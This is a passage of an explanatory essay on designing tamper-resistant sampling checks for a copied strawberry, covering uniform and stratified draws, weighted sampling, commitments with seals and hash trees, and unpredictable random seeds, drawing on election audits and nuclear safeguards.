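Starting again after a failed check is worse than extending the sample. If a producer can blame each failure on bad luck and get a new sample of 299 cells, up to ten samples in all, a fruit with 1% altered cells will pass about 40% of the time. IPPC calls it "unacceptable" to repeat the sampling in the hope of a different result, and allows a repeat only for a specific technical reason, such as a suspicion that the inspector applied the method wrongly. The verifier of a strawberry should decide in advance which technical reasons would justify a repeat, such as a damaged slice or a microscope out of adjustment, and should not let the producer judge whether one applies.

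### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the verifier examines 299 cells and finds none altered. If 1% or more of the cells had been altered, a check like this would have passed the fruit less than 5% of the time. People usually shorten this to "95% confidence that less than 1% is altered", which is easily misread as a 95% probability that this particular fruit is good.

If a producer alters 1% of the cells in every fruit it makes, about 50 out of 1,000 fruits pass a check with "95% confidence", and all 50 are altered. If another producer never alters anything, all 1,000 of its fruits pass and all are sound. The verifier runs the same check and quotes the same 95% in both cases, so 95% can't be the probability that a fruit which passed is sound.

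Aslam and colleagues correctly define their error as the chance that an audit finds nothing given that the outcome is wrong. It is easy to reverse this kind of conditional probability, as IPPC does. It first defines the confidence level correctly, as the probability of detecting a consignment that is infested beyond the chosen level, but later says that when inspectors find no pest, the confidence level "gives a probability that the tolerance level is not exceeded".

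A verifier can also choose the sample size first and then work out what the result excludes. If it examines n cells and none is altered, the largest altered fraction that would still have passed 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 100 cells, the bound is just under 3%. ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, publishes a method for samples like this with no defects in them. A sample that does contain defects gives a looser bound. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) gives the figures for an inspection of 1,000 paper ballots. If none has an error, the auditors have 99% confidence that the error rate is below 0.46%, and if one does, the bound rises to about 0.66%. As before, these bounds describe how often the method would mislead someone and do not give a probability for the ballots at hand.

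### Adding a prior

To get a probability for this fruit, the verifier needs to know how likely the producer was to alter it in the first place. Bayes' rule combines that prior probability with the result of the check. In the simplest case there are only two possibilities: either the fruit is sound, or the producer altered 1% of the cells. If the prior probability of alteration is a, then after a pass it is:

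0.05a / (0.05a + (1 − a))

The numerator is the chance that the fruit is altered and still passes. The denominator is the total chance that it passes, given that a sound fruit always passes. A pass divides the odds of alteration by 20.

| Probability of alteration before the check | After a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

After a pass, someone who began with an even chance ends up close to the 5% that people tend to read into the confidence statement. Someone with good reason to suspect the producer is right to remain suspicious. An information document on food sampling from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, covers Bayesian plans in a separate part. These plans use a different measure, the "specific consumer risk", which is the chance that something already accepted is bad.

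The two possibilities in the table leave out the one a clever producer would choose, which is to alter only a small number of cells. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that the fruit is sound, that 100 cells are altered, or that 19,600 are. After 299 clean cells, the probability of 19,600 altered cells drops from 33% to about 2.5%. But a fruit with 100 altered cells passes this check 98.5% of the time, almost as often as a sound one. Its probability rises from 33% to 48%, because the three probabilities must still add up to 100%. The verifier now has good evidence against widespread alteration, but still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the fruit has been altered.

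A capable producer makes the prior harder to choose because it can respond to the plan. If it knows that the verifier will examine 299 cells, it has good reason to alter 100 cells but little reason to alter 19,600. A prior based on how producers behaved under a different check is therefore out of date once the verifier announces this one.

The same difficulty affects ISO's two-stage plans, which let the user choose a low, middle or high level of "Trust" and examine fewer items when trust is high. ISO suggests basing the level on earlier inspections, which gives suppliers an incentive to improve. This is sensible for a factory with a stable process, but a patient producer could deliver a series of perfect strawberries to qualify for the smaller sample, then alter the next one. If the verifier can't rule that out, it should calculate the sample size as if it had never inspected that producer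 before.

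## Which cells to examine when the producer knows the method

The sample sizes worked out so far depend on a uniform draw, in which every possible set of 299 cells is equally likely. Examining cells spaced evenly through the fruit, or a few blocks of neighbouring cells, can cut the detection probability from 95% to 1% when the producer knows the method. These alternatives may look smarter or take less work, and they can work well against accidental faults.

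A producer who knows the method knows everything about how the verifier picks cells except the random values. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, assume the same about someone who rigs an election, because a law or public document may describe the audit method. The cheat doesn't know which precincts the auditors will check, but does know how likely they are to check each one.

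### Why no method beats a uniform draw

Suppose a fruit has five cells, the producer alters two of them, and the verifier examines two. The producer can choose among ten pairs. If the verifier always examines cells 1 and 2, it misses the three pairs made up of cells 3, 4 and 5. The evasion probability averaged over all ten pairs is 30%, but a producer that knows the method picks one of those three pairs and passes every time. If the verifier draws its two cells at random, the average is still 30%, but every pair has the same 30% chance of passing, so no choice of pair improves the producer's odds.

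The same is true of a fruit of any size, with N cells, m of them altered and n examined:

1. Take any sample of n cells. It misses the altered cells if all m of them lie among the other N − n cells. Of the C(N, m) sets that the producer could alter, the sample misses C(N − n, m). As a share, that is C(N − n, m) / C(N, m), which equals C(N − m, n) / C(N, n), because m and n can change places. The share is the same for every sample of n cells.
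2. Any method that examines n cells either uses one such sample or chooses among several with certain probabilities. Since every sample misses the same share of sets, the evasion probability averaged over all sets of m altered cells is C(N − m, n) / C(N, n), whatever the method.
3. The producer picks the set with the highest evasion probability, which cannot be lower than the average. Under a uniform draw, every set has exactly the average value, so no method has a better worst case.

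The producer can guarantee itself the same figure by placing its m alterations at random. It then passes with probability C(N − m, n) / C(N, n), whichever n cells the verifier examines. Neither side can therefore improve on choosing at random. Game theorists call contests like this "inspection games".

Choosing each cell based on earlier results does not help, at least if each test returns only "altered" or "not altered". An altered fruit passes a zero-failure plan only if every result is clean, and the verifier has nothing to react to when every result is clean.

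Statisticians have reached similar conclusions about estimating averages, a different task from catching an alteration. Stenger (1979), in *A Minimax Approach to Randomization and Estimation in Survey Sampling*, showed that under certain conditions, drawing a simple random sample and using its average gives the smallest worst-case error. Malinovsky and Rinott (2010), in *Invariant and Minimax Estimation of Quantiles in Finite Populations*, use the word "equalizer" for an estimator whose expected loss is the same whatever the true values are. Similarly, if the checker draws cells uniformly, the probability that alterations escape detection doesn't depend on where they are.

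### Every 6,555th cell

If the producer alters a single cell, only that cell's chance of selection matters. If the producer alters more than one, giving every cell an equal chance of selection is not enough to make the method safe, though people sometimes conclude that it is.

A regular grid gives every cell an equal chance of being checked. The verifier picks a random starting number from 1 to 6,555 and then takes every 6,555th cell on the list, which yields 299 cells (or 300, for the lowest 55 starting numbers). But there are only 6,555 possible samples, and no two share a cell. A producer that alters 1% of the fruit, or 19,600 cells, can confine the changes to 66 of these samples, altering every cell in 65 of them and some cells in the last. The verifier catches it only if the starting number selects one of those 66, which happens about 1% of the time. If the producer alters half the fruit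 in this way, the verifier catches it half the time, so against this producer checking 299 cells works no better than checking a single cell picked at random.

Biologists often sample on a grid, which suits their purposes because the cells they count are not positioned to avoid it. *Allopregnanolone Reinstates Tyrosine Hydroxylase Immunoreactive Neurons and Motor Performance*, a study of mice with a condition resembling Parkinson's disease, counted neurons in every sixth slice of brain from a random start, in squares 50 micrometres wide on a 200-micrometre grid.

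A grid with a random start selects cells in fixed groups, so if cell 1 is in the sample, cell 6,556 is too. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, proved that, when estimating a total, a method reaches the best possible worst-case error only if the selection of one item is independent of the selection of any other. Kallus (2020), in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, studied experiments in which researchers split subjects into two groups and treat one. When no known information distinguishes the subjects, a completely random split is best. Fixing the two groups in advance and randomising only which one gets the treatment is far worse. A grid has much the same flaw, because only the choice of group is random.

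Using several starting numbers helps a little. With 13 random starts and 23 cells from each, the verifier still examines 299 cells but has only about a 12% chance of catching a producer that fills whole grid positions. Shuffling the list at random solves the problem if the producer can neither foresee the shuffle nor change the fruit afterwards, because taking every 6,555th cell of a shuffled list gives a uniform sample.

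Grids do have one advantage, which is that they leave no large region unexamined. A uniform draw can miss one by chance. If the producer alters every cell in one region of 6,555 cells, a uniform draw of 299 cells misses that region 37% of the time.

The verifier can keep most of this advantage by dividing the fruit into 299 regions of about 6,555 cells each and drawing one cell from each region, using a separate random number for each. It then always catches a producer that alters a whole region. If the producer alters 1% of the fruit, its best response is to spread the alterations evenly over the regions, but it still passes only 0.99^299, or about 5%, of the time. I think this is a better default than a plain uniform draw, because it does better against large lumps and its worst case is practically the same.

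### Blocks of neighbouring cells

Cutting ten small blocks out of a strawberry takes less preparation than digging out 299 separate cells. If each block contains 30 cells, the verifier still examines 300. If the alterations are scattered, the verifier still has about a 95% chance of finding one.

But the producer can put its alterations into whole blocks. If it knows where the block boundaries are, it can alter all the cells in 1% of the blocks and none anywhere else. Every block is then entirely altered or entirely sound, so the first cell from a block reveals as much as all 30. What counts is the number of blocks:

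| Blocks examined | Cells in each | Chance of catching 1% altered in whole blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 30 | 10% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

To get back to 95% with blocks of 30, the verifier needs 299 blocks, or 8,970 cells. That would take the five microscopes about 28 years instead of one. Blocks are worth using only if preparing a location takes far more work than examining the cells there, but at this level of detail examining the cells takes far more work.

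Election auditors face the same problem, because a precinct is a block of votes. Aslam and colleagues prefer smaller blocks where possible. For example, officials can divide paper absentee ballots into batches of a standard size before scanning them, though this is harder when electronic voting machines record very different numbers of votes.

### Large cells and small ones

As noted earlier, picking cells by random points in the fruit favours large cells, which gives the producer a reason to alter small ones.

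Suppose the fruit has at least 19,600 cells that are half as wide as the average, and so have an eighth of the average volume. If the producer alters 19,600 of these, it has altered 1% of the cells but only 0.125% of the volume. With 299 random points, the verifier detects the alteration 31% of the time, and would need about 2,400 points to detect it 95% of the time.

Picking cells from thin slices causes a milder version of this problem. Stereology is the study of three-dimensional structure from flat slices, and *A short primer on lung stereology* explains that a slice's chance of cutting through an object is proportional to the object's height, so large objects are over-represented. A cell half as tall as the average is half as likely to appear. If the verifier took each of its 299 cells from a separate random slice, it would catch the same producer about 78% of the time.

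Stereologists solved this with the disector, a pair of slices a known distance apart. They count a cell only if it appears in one slice but not the other, which means that its top lies between the two. *Assessing particle and fiber toxicology in the respiratory system* explains that this works because an object with a simple, regular shape has only one top, so each cell is counted once, whatever its size. Any other unique point would also work, such as the centre, which the earlier rule uses to assign each cell to a cube.

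The choice of the point used to count each cell matters more when a producer might exploit it. *The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient for Estimation of Total Number* recommends counting cells by a small feature with strong contrast, and says the nucleus is best for most cell types. But a producer could then keep a cell out of the sample by leaving out its nucleus. The verifier should instead use a point that it can work out from the cell's outer wall.

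Even with a suitable point, drawing cubes is not quite the same as drawing cells. The fruit averages about 1.4 cells per cube, but some cubes may contain the centres of five small cells. If the producer alters every cell in 3,920 such cubes, it has again altered 19,600 cells, but these cubes make up only 0.28% of the total. A draw of 299 cubes detects the alteration 57% of the time.

If the verifier has a complete list of cells, it can simply draw from the list. Otherwise it can use this procedure:

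1. Set an upper limit on the number of cell centres in any cube, say eight, and a rule for numbering them, such as from top to bottom.
2. Draw a random cube and a random number from one to eight.
3. If the cube has a cell with that number, examine it. If not, go back to step 2.

Every cell in the fruit then has the same chance of being chosen on each attempt, and the verifier needs to count cells only in the cubes it draws. With 1.4 cells per cube, the verifier needs nearly six attempts on average to get a cell. The procedure fails if a cube contains more than eight cell centres, so the verifier should confirm the limit with a scan or set it high to be safe.

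### Cells that the instrument cannot reach

Some cells may be impossible to examine. For example, the knife might tear the tissue touching the hard achenes, or the clamp that holds the fruit might crush the cells beneath it. If the producer knows which cells these are, it can alter all of them without risk of detection.

Biologists often leave out part of the tissue when they count cells. *Parallel trends in cortical gray and white matter architecture and connections* examined brain slices 10 to 15 micrometres thick and skipped at least 2 micrometres at the top and bottom of each, because cutting can pull cells out of the surface. At least a quarter of the thickness therefore went uncounted. This is fine for estimating the number of cells, since the skipped tissue is much like the rest. It can also be acceptable to a verifier if the positions of the cuts are random, because the producer then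 can't be sure that any particular cell will fall in a skipped layer. This reasoning doesn't cover tissue that the verifier can never reach, wherever it cuts.

Suppose the verifier cannot reach 2% of the cells, draws 299 from the remaining 98%, and finds none altered. The usual statement, that less than 1% is altered, then applies only to the reachable cells. For the whole fruit, the verifier has to assume that every unreachable cell is altered, so the limit becomes 2% plus 1% of 98%, or just under 3%. A larger sample cannot bring this limit below 2%. If altering the unreachable cells would be enough to defeat the purpose of the copy, the verifier needs another instrument to examine them.

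An inspector could safely count any unreachable cell in the sample as altered, like the missing ballots described earlier, but the check would be useless here because a perfect copy would fail 99.8% of the time.

The verifier must not replace an unreachable cell with its neighbour without reporting it. Otherwise, a producer could build its altered cells to fall apart when cut, and the verifier would discard each one as a spoiled specimen and examine a sound cell instead. The original strawberry offers some protection, because the verifier cuts the same location in both fruits and can count it as a difference if cells keep breaking in the copy but not in the original.

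### A separate draw for each tissue

Stratification means dividing the fruit's cells into groups, called strata, and sampling a set number from each. Nuclear inspectors stratify because different materials need different measurements. A verifier might stratify the fruit because a test that works on soft flesh does not work on the skin.

Say the fruit has 100,000 cells in its outer layer, 1.2 million in the cortex (the outer flesh) and 660,000 in the pith (the core). These numbers are made up for illustration. The verifier announces how many cells it will draw from each tissue, and the producer then places 19,600 alterations wherever they are hardest to find:

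| Drawn from outer layer | Drawn from cortex | Drawn from pith | Where the producer puts its alterations | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 183 | 101 | spread over all three | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | cortex | 81% |
| 200 | 20 | 79 | cortex | 28% |

Drawing cells in proportion to the number in each tissue is safe even when the producer knows the method. Drawing equally from each tissue leaves the cortex thinly covered because it is the largest. Concentrating on the skin is a poor choice even for an examiner who believes alterations are most likely there, because a producer who knows the plan is least likely to alter the skin.

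A verifier may still have good reason to sample more cells from one tissue. Fifteen clean cells from the outer layer show only that less than about 18% of that layer is altered, at the usual 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the verifier should draw 284 more cells from the outer layer and keep the 183 and 101 from the other tissues. Adding cells takes more time but doesn't weaken the check on any tissue, whereas moving cells from one tissue to another makes it easier for the producer to hide alterations in the tissue that is now sampled less.

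Checking the plan one tissue at a time is also a mistake. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) point out that inspectors have traditionally calculated the chance of detecting a "significant quantity" of nuclear material taken from one stratum, although someone could take part of it from each of several. In a made-up but realistic uranium enrichment plant with three strata, the lowest detection probability for any single stratum was 13.2%. Taking material from two strata could cut it to 11.2%. In an example with plutonium, the figure fell from 90.8% to 84.6%.

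The uranium example also shows that the best combination can be hard to guess. The natural uranium was the weakest stratum on its own, but the diverter's best plan took nothing from it. Most of the material came from a single cylinder of enriched uranium, which held 80% of the quantity needed. Inspectors measured 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they had an 8.8% chance of picking that one. Taking the rest from a second enriched cylinder would have nearly doubled the risk, so the diverter took it from the depleted uranium.

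Because strawberry cells are so small and numerous, combining tissues lowers the detection probability in the proportional plan above by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When the units are fewer and larger, the verifier should compute the producer's best combination. This took Bevill and colleagues less than a third of a second once they had calculated the figures for each stratum.

### When some cells matter more than others

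A uniform draw is the best choice when all cells matter equally, but not when altering one cell is worth ten times as much to the producer as altering another.

A cheat can move more votes in a large precinct. Rivest (2007) notes in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* that if auditors sample precincts uniformly, the cheat may do best to corrupt only a few of the largest. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Jaech and Donoho (1989) observed in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the inspection agency's usual formula assumes all items in a stratum have the same weight, which is rarely exactly true.

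Aslam and colleagues measured the effect with 2004 data from an Ohio congressional district that had 640 precincts of between 132 and 1,637 votes. They again supposed a 1% margin and a cheat who moves at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. If the precincts were all the same size, the cheat would have to alter at least 16 to produce a false win, and auditors who checked 93 at random would have a 92% chance of finding one of them. With the real sizes, altering the seven largest precincts would be enough, and checking 93 at random would give only a 67% chance of finding one.

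Auditors could make up for this by drawing more precincts uniformly, but they would need 193 precincts and would have to count about 95,000 votes by hand. Aslam and colleagues recommend giving larger precincts a higher chance of being drawn, which reduces the work to about 92 precincts and 50,000 votes for the same 92%.

Their preferred method starts with an upper limit, e, on the damage that a cheat can do in each precinct. Let E be the sum of these limits and M the total damage needed to change the result. The auditors make repeated draws, each of which selects a precinct with probability e/E. (They return each precinct to the pool, so it can come up twice.) Any set of precincts that could together do damage M has a probability of at least M/E of being hit on each draw, so for a permitted evasion probability β the number of draws is:

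t = ln(β) / ln(1 − M/E), rounded up

This is the earlier formula for a zero-failure plan, with the altered fraction replaced by the share of the total damage.

Suppose that 60,000 of the strawberry's cells belong to the vascular bundles, the strands that carry water and sugar, and that altering one of these does ten times as much damage as altering one of the 1.9 million ordinary cells. If an ordinary cell counts as one unit, altering every cell would do 60,000 × 10 + 1,900,000, or 2.5 million, units of damage. The verifier wants a 95% chance of catching alterations that do 1% of that damage, or 25,000 units. The formula gives 299 draws, of which about 72 will select vascular cells and 227 ordinary ones.

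| What the producer alters | Uniform draw of 299 cells | Weighted draw, 299 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 vascular cells | 32% | 95% |
| 1,250 vascular and 12,500 ordinary cells | 88% | 95% |
| 25,000 ordinary cells | 98% | 95% |

Each row does the same damage. The producer picks the first row under the uniform draw, and the verifier would need about 2,350 cells to catch it 95% of the time. Under the weighted draw, the producer gains nothing by choosing one row over another.

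Aslam and colleagues also describe a method that selects each precinct independently with probability 1 − β^(e/M), where e is the precinct's damage limit. A precinct then escapes selection with probability β^(e/M). The chance that two precincts both escape is β^((e₁ + e₂)/M), the same as for one precinct with their combined limit, so the cheat gains nothing by splitting the damage differently. This method is slightly less efficient but easier to adjust. If the verifier learns after the draw that some cells matter more than it thought and should have had selection probability p′ instead of p, it can select each of those cells not already drawn with probability (p′ − p)/(1 − p).

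These results depend on the weights the verifier chooses. If the verifier gives vascular cells extra weight but they matter no more than the others, a producer can alter 19,600 ordinary cells and face a 90% chance of detection instead of 95%. This reduction is modest, but it grows if the verifier gives one tissue most of the total weight.

The weights should also measure damage, not suspicion. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, consider an inspector searching for one bad item, such as a container of contraband, who knows how likely each item is to be the bad one. If the inspector picks items at random and may pick the same one again, the best plan is to select each with a probability proportional to the square root of its suspicion. Suppose there are 100 items, and ten of them together carry half the suspicion.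 On average, a uniform search and a search in direct proportion to suspicion both take 100 inspections, while the square-root rule takes 80.

That saving depends on the bad item staying where the inspector expects it. A smuggler who knows the rule puts the item among the 90 that look innocent, where finding it takes 120 inspections on average, more than if the inspector had ignored suspicion. Weights based on damage don't have this weakness, because moving alterations to other cells doesn't make those cells more useful to the producer.

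Weighting saves little work when a single cell can do all the damage. Rivest caps the size of any precinct at the amount the cheat needs, because any excess is useless. For a cell at that cap, e equals M, and the selection probability becomes 1 − β, or 95%. If the strawberry has 1,000 such cells, the verifier must examine about 950 of them.

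## Fixing the object before the locations are drawn

Every detection probability so far assumes that the producer cannot foresee the draw or change the fruit afterwards. Both conditions depend on the order of events. The producer must finish the fruit and hand it over, and the verifier must fix it so that nothing in it can change, before anyone draws the locations.

If 1% of the cells are altered, a producer that still has the fruit when it learns which 299 cells were drawn can restore the three or so altered ones among them and leave almost 19,600 others altered.

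### Custody, seals and freezing

To fix the object physically, the verifier first takes it from the producer, locks it in a container and seals the container. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container, but doesn't keep anyone out. It is reliable only if the producer can't forge it or get in another way. The verifier should therefore make its own seal with a pattern that is hard to copy, such as glitter set in varnish, and photograph it for later comparison.

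The fruit can also change without anyone touching it. An ordinary strawberry softens and decays, and a producer able to build cells to order might build some that react to being examined. For example, an alteration could dissolve when a knife cuts nearby. The verifier therefore needs to stop the chemistry in the tissue before the locations are drawn.

Deep cold can stop a strawberry from changing, but the centre of a whole one, about 14 mm down, freezes so slowly that ice crystals grow and tear the cells. Microscopists avoid the crystals by freezing tissue under high pressure, but this works only for pieces a fraction of a millimetre thick. The alternative is chemical fixation, in which compounds such as aldehydes link the proteins together and hold the structure in place. These compounds spread inward by diffusion, so reaching twice as deep takes about four times as long, and the middle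 of a whole fruit can go on changing for hours. The locations can't be drawn until the fixative has reached the middle. Cutting the fruit into slabs speeds this up, but the verifier must then cut and fix all of it before the draw, and treat the original in the same way.

Cryptographers call a step that fixes something like this a commitment. With a digital record, they can state exactly what a cheat would have to do to break the commitment, and they have good reason to think that nobody can do it. Custody, seals and fixation serve the same purpose for a physical object, but they depend on locks, guards and chemistry instead of mathematics, and a capable producer may know of a weakness that the verifier doesn't. The verifier can hire people to try to defeat the seals on a practice fruit, but if they fail, that shows only that those people couldn't do it.

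Fixation also ruins the strawberry as food. If someone needs it fresh, the verifier can rely only on custody, and should leave as little time as possible between the handover, the draw and the examination.

### Fixing records with a hash

The verifier may also want the producer's log of what it built at each location, to compare with what the microscope finds. If the producer could write the log after the draw, it would only have to make 299 entries convincing. But the producer may refuse to hand over the whole log before the draw, since that would reveal how it makes strawberries.

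A cryptographic hash function solves the first problem. It turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two files that share one. If the producer publishes the hash of its log before the draw and hands over the log afterwards, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the log has changed.

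To keep most of the log private, the producer can hash each entry separately and reveal only the entries that the draw selects. Short entries are easy to guess, though. If an entry gives one of 10 cell types and one of 100 volumes, the verifier can hash all 1,000 combinations and see which one matches. The producer prevents this by adding a different long random string, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it. When the draw selects an entry, the producer reveals both the entry and its salt.

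The hashes for 1.96 million cells take up about 63 megabytes. A hash tree lets the producer publish just one hash instead. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The producer hashes each salted entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It does the same again to get two, and again to get one, called the root.
3. It publishes the root before the draw.
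4. If the draw selects entry 3, the producer reveals that entry and its salt, the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches.

The strawberry's tree has 21 levels, so opening one entry takes 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The hashes for all 299 openings total about 200 kilobytes.

None of this stops the producer from changing the strawberry itself. If the verifier scans it and hashes the scan, the producer can't change the scan, but it can still change details of the fruit that are too small for the scan to show. The producer can also commit to a false log, but it must choose the false entries before it knows which entries the verifier will compare with the fruit.

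### If the producer can guess the sample

Fixing the fruit first does not help if the producer already knows roughly where the verifier will look. Suppose the verifier prepares 20 plans, each a list of 4,603 cells, and will roll a 20-sided die to choose which plan to use. A random sample of 4,603 cells has a 99% chance of catching the producer if 0.1% of the cells are altered. But the 20 plans together cover at most 92,060 cells. A producer that has seen them can alter any of the other 1.87 million, about 95% of the fruit, and pass every time.

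Publishing more plans helps less than one might expect. If the verifier publishes 2,900 random plans of this size, they contain over 13 million entries, nearly seven times the number of cells, but by chance about 2,100 cells still appear in none of them. A producer that needs to alter 1,960 cells can make all its changes in those cells.

Election auditors faced a version of this problem when they considered using printed tables of random numbers, such as the RAND Corporation's book *A Million Random Digits*. An auditor rolls a few dice to pick a starting point in the table and reads forward from there. This requires no computer, but a cheat can read the same table. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, simulated a cheat who knows the table but not the starting point.

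The cheat has two advantages. In a table of 200,000 entries covering 1,000 precincts, each precinct appears 200 times on average, but some appear only about 160 times, and the cheat can corrupt those. The entries also come in a fixed order, so the corrupted precincts may bunch together in some stretches of the table and be absent from others. With 10 precincts corrupted, Rescorla found:

| Intended detection probability | Precincts to audit in theory | Precincts to audit against this cheat |
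|---|---|---|
| 80% | 148 | 190 |
| 90% | 205 | 270 |
| 95% | 258 | 340 |
| 99% | 368 | about 540 |

An auditor who stops at 368 precincts gives the cheat about a 4% chance of escaping, instead of the intended 1%. Rescorla calls this advantage modest. He thinks it is probably too small to affect whether someone attacks an election, but useful to someone who will attack anyway. His simulated cheat used a rough rule, picking 10 precincts from the 20 drawn least often, so a cleverer cheat might do better.

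The danger is much greater if a cheating producer writes the table. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Election Audits with Low-Entropy Randomness* (Heninger, 2010) describes an audit that samples 50 ballots from 100 million, of which 2% are fraudulent. A truly random sample catches the fraud about 63% of the time, but with a rigged table of 100 million entries, this falls to about 2%. If finding a certain kind of hidden pattern in a large network is as hard as cryptographers think, nobody can tell the rigged table from a random one by examining it. A verifier should therefore never accept a table, or a "randomly shuffled" list of cells, from the producer.

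### Short seeds and long samples

The remedy is to replace the table with a cryptographic generator, a public procedure that expands a short random seed into as many numbers as the verifier needs. The same seed always gives the same numbers, but changing one digit gives a completely different sequence. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) argued for such generators when several experts wanted election officials to use only dice. Officials can publish the seed once they have drawn it, so anyone can rerun the procedure and confirm the sample. They must draw the seed only after committing irrevocably to all results, and draw a new one for each sample.

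Rescorla also concluded that generators appear safe with seeds of modest size. A generator is stronger than a table with the same number of starting points because its sequences don't overlap. In a table, two neighbouring starting points give almost the same sample.

In the strawberry example, the producer has little advantage left. Six ten-sided dice give a million possible seeds, each producing a plan of 4,603 cells. On average, each cell appears in about 2,350 plans. If the producer works through all million plans and alters the 1,960 cells that appear least often, those cells still appear in about 2,185 plans each. Its chance of passing rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

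A producer with a lot of computing power might find a better set of cells than that, so the verifier should use a seed too long to search. Listing every plan that a 20-digit seed could generate would take about 3,000 years at a billion plans a second. A very capable producer might have far more computing power, but rolling dice for a 50-digit seed would take the verifier only a few more minutes.

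### Who makes the draw

In Ohio's recount of the 2004 presidential election, each county had to count 3% of its ballots by hand, from precincts picked at random, and compare the result with the machine count. If the counts didn't match on either of two attempts, the county had to count every ballot by hand. *Workers accused of fudging ’04 recount* (Mazzolini, 2006) reports a special prosecutor's account that election workers in Cuyahoga County opened the ballots days before the public recount, counted some by hand and excluded the precincts that didn't match. He said that on the day of the recount they pretended to choose precincts at random in front of dozens of witnesses. Their sample of 34 precincts out of 1,436 matched, and the machines counted the rest.

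The head of the county's elections board said that the workers had followed procedures in place for 23 years. He acknowledged that the choice of precincts was not completely random, since it left out those with 550 votes or fewer and those where the number of ballots handed out didn't match the number cast. According to Salon (2007), the prosecutor blamed the rigging on laziness rather than politics.

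The court case ended without a finding of guilt. A jury convicted two employees of negligent misconduct in January 2007, but a judge later ordered a new trial. Turner (2007), in *Elections board workers take plea deal*, reports that they then pleaded no contest and accepted probation without admitting wrongdoing.

If the prosecutor's account is right, the size of the sample made no difference. If 10% of the precincts had a mismatch, a random draw of 34 would have included at least one of them about 97% of the time, but a sample taken only from precincts already known to match would never include one. The people who chose the sample had looked at the ballots first, and a failed check would have meant much more work for them. In the strawberry check, nobody should look closely at any cell before the draw, and nobody who gains from a pass should control the draw.

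Even well-meaning people are poor at choosing at random. Sridhar and Rivest (2018), in *k-Cut*, studied picking a ballot by cutting a stack like a deck of cards. They made 1,680 cuts themselves on a stack of 150. Only 38 moved fewer than ten ballots and only 16 moved 140 or more, where uniformly random cuts would have averaged 112 of each. Six cuts in a row brought the choice very close to uniform. They also insist on fixing the number of cuts in advance, so that the person cutting can't stop when a ballot they like is on top.

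#### Public dice

In November 2023, officials in Pennsylvania rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one by one, to get the seed 45030941235188209407. They entered it into software that selected batches of ballots for audit, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice*. In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice. The county's Registrar of Voters publishes the seed and names the random number generator, so observers with the list of ballots can reproduce the sample.

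Dice are easy to understand, but Calandrino and colleagues point out that watching a roll doesn't prove it fair. Someone skilled at sleight of hand can swap in a loaded die or put something sticky on one side. This matters most if officials use the dice to pick each item directly. If a cheat can keep one die from ever landing below five, items whose numbers contain only digits below five will never be picked. Picking directly is also slow, since choosing 4,603 cells at five seconds a roll would take more than six hours.

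If the dice only provide a seed, the same loaded die does almost no harm, because halving the number of possible 20-digit seeds still leaves far too many to search. However, a cheat who controls all 20 dice can choose the seed and therefore the sample.

#### Envelopes and coin-flipping

Calandrino and colleagues suggest that several people with different interests each privately roll five ten-sided dice ten times, write down the 50 digits and seal the sheet in an envelope. They put their envelopes into a transparent locked box. Officials then open the envelopes in public, and a computer uses a hash function to combine all the digits into one seed.

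The seed is unpredictable as long as one participant is honest, because the others have to choose their numbers without knowing hers, even if they work together. A verifier and a producer can use the same method to protect themselves from each other. The producer has a legitimate interest in this protection, since a hostile verifier could otherwise pick cells it already knows to be faulty.

They can do it at a distance by publishing hashes instead of using envelopes. Each side picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number, and the two sides combine the numbers to get the seed.

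With hashes, whoever reveals last already knows the other number and can work out the sample before deciding whether to reveal. If the producer doesn't like the sample, it can claim that its computer has crashed. If the verifier then starts again, the producer has a second chance, and an evasion probability of 5% becomes almost 10%. The locked box avoids this because nobody can take an envelope back. A verifier using hashes needs a rule that a producer who doesn't reveal its number fails the check.

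#### A randomness beacon

A randomness beacon is a public service that emits random values on a schedule. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, which produces a value every three seconds and is run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. The operators compute each value together, and nobody can know it early unless at least a set number of them collude. Each round has only one valid value, so nobody can choose between several. Anyone can check the value later.

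Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO, a public source of randomness used by the Ethereum blockchain, because the participants who act last in each period can bias the result.

For a strawberry, the beacon seems the best main source of randomness, because neither side contributes to its value and so nobody can gain an advantage by revealing a contribution last. A verifier who doesn't want to depend on the beacon's operators can combine its value with numbers from sealed envelopes. The envelopes must go into the box before the beacon value appears, or whoever seals the last one could choose its number to influence the combined result.

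### The NoCherry protocol

Karamuk and colleagues combined these parts in NoCherry, their protocol for sampling private datasets. It works like this:

1. The data holder hashes each item, adds a salt and hashes the result again.
2. It lists all the salted hashes in one document, along with the number of items, the share it will open and a name for the audit. It also includes the number of the current beacon round, called *a*, and signs the document.
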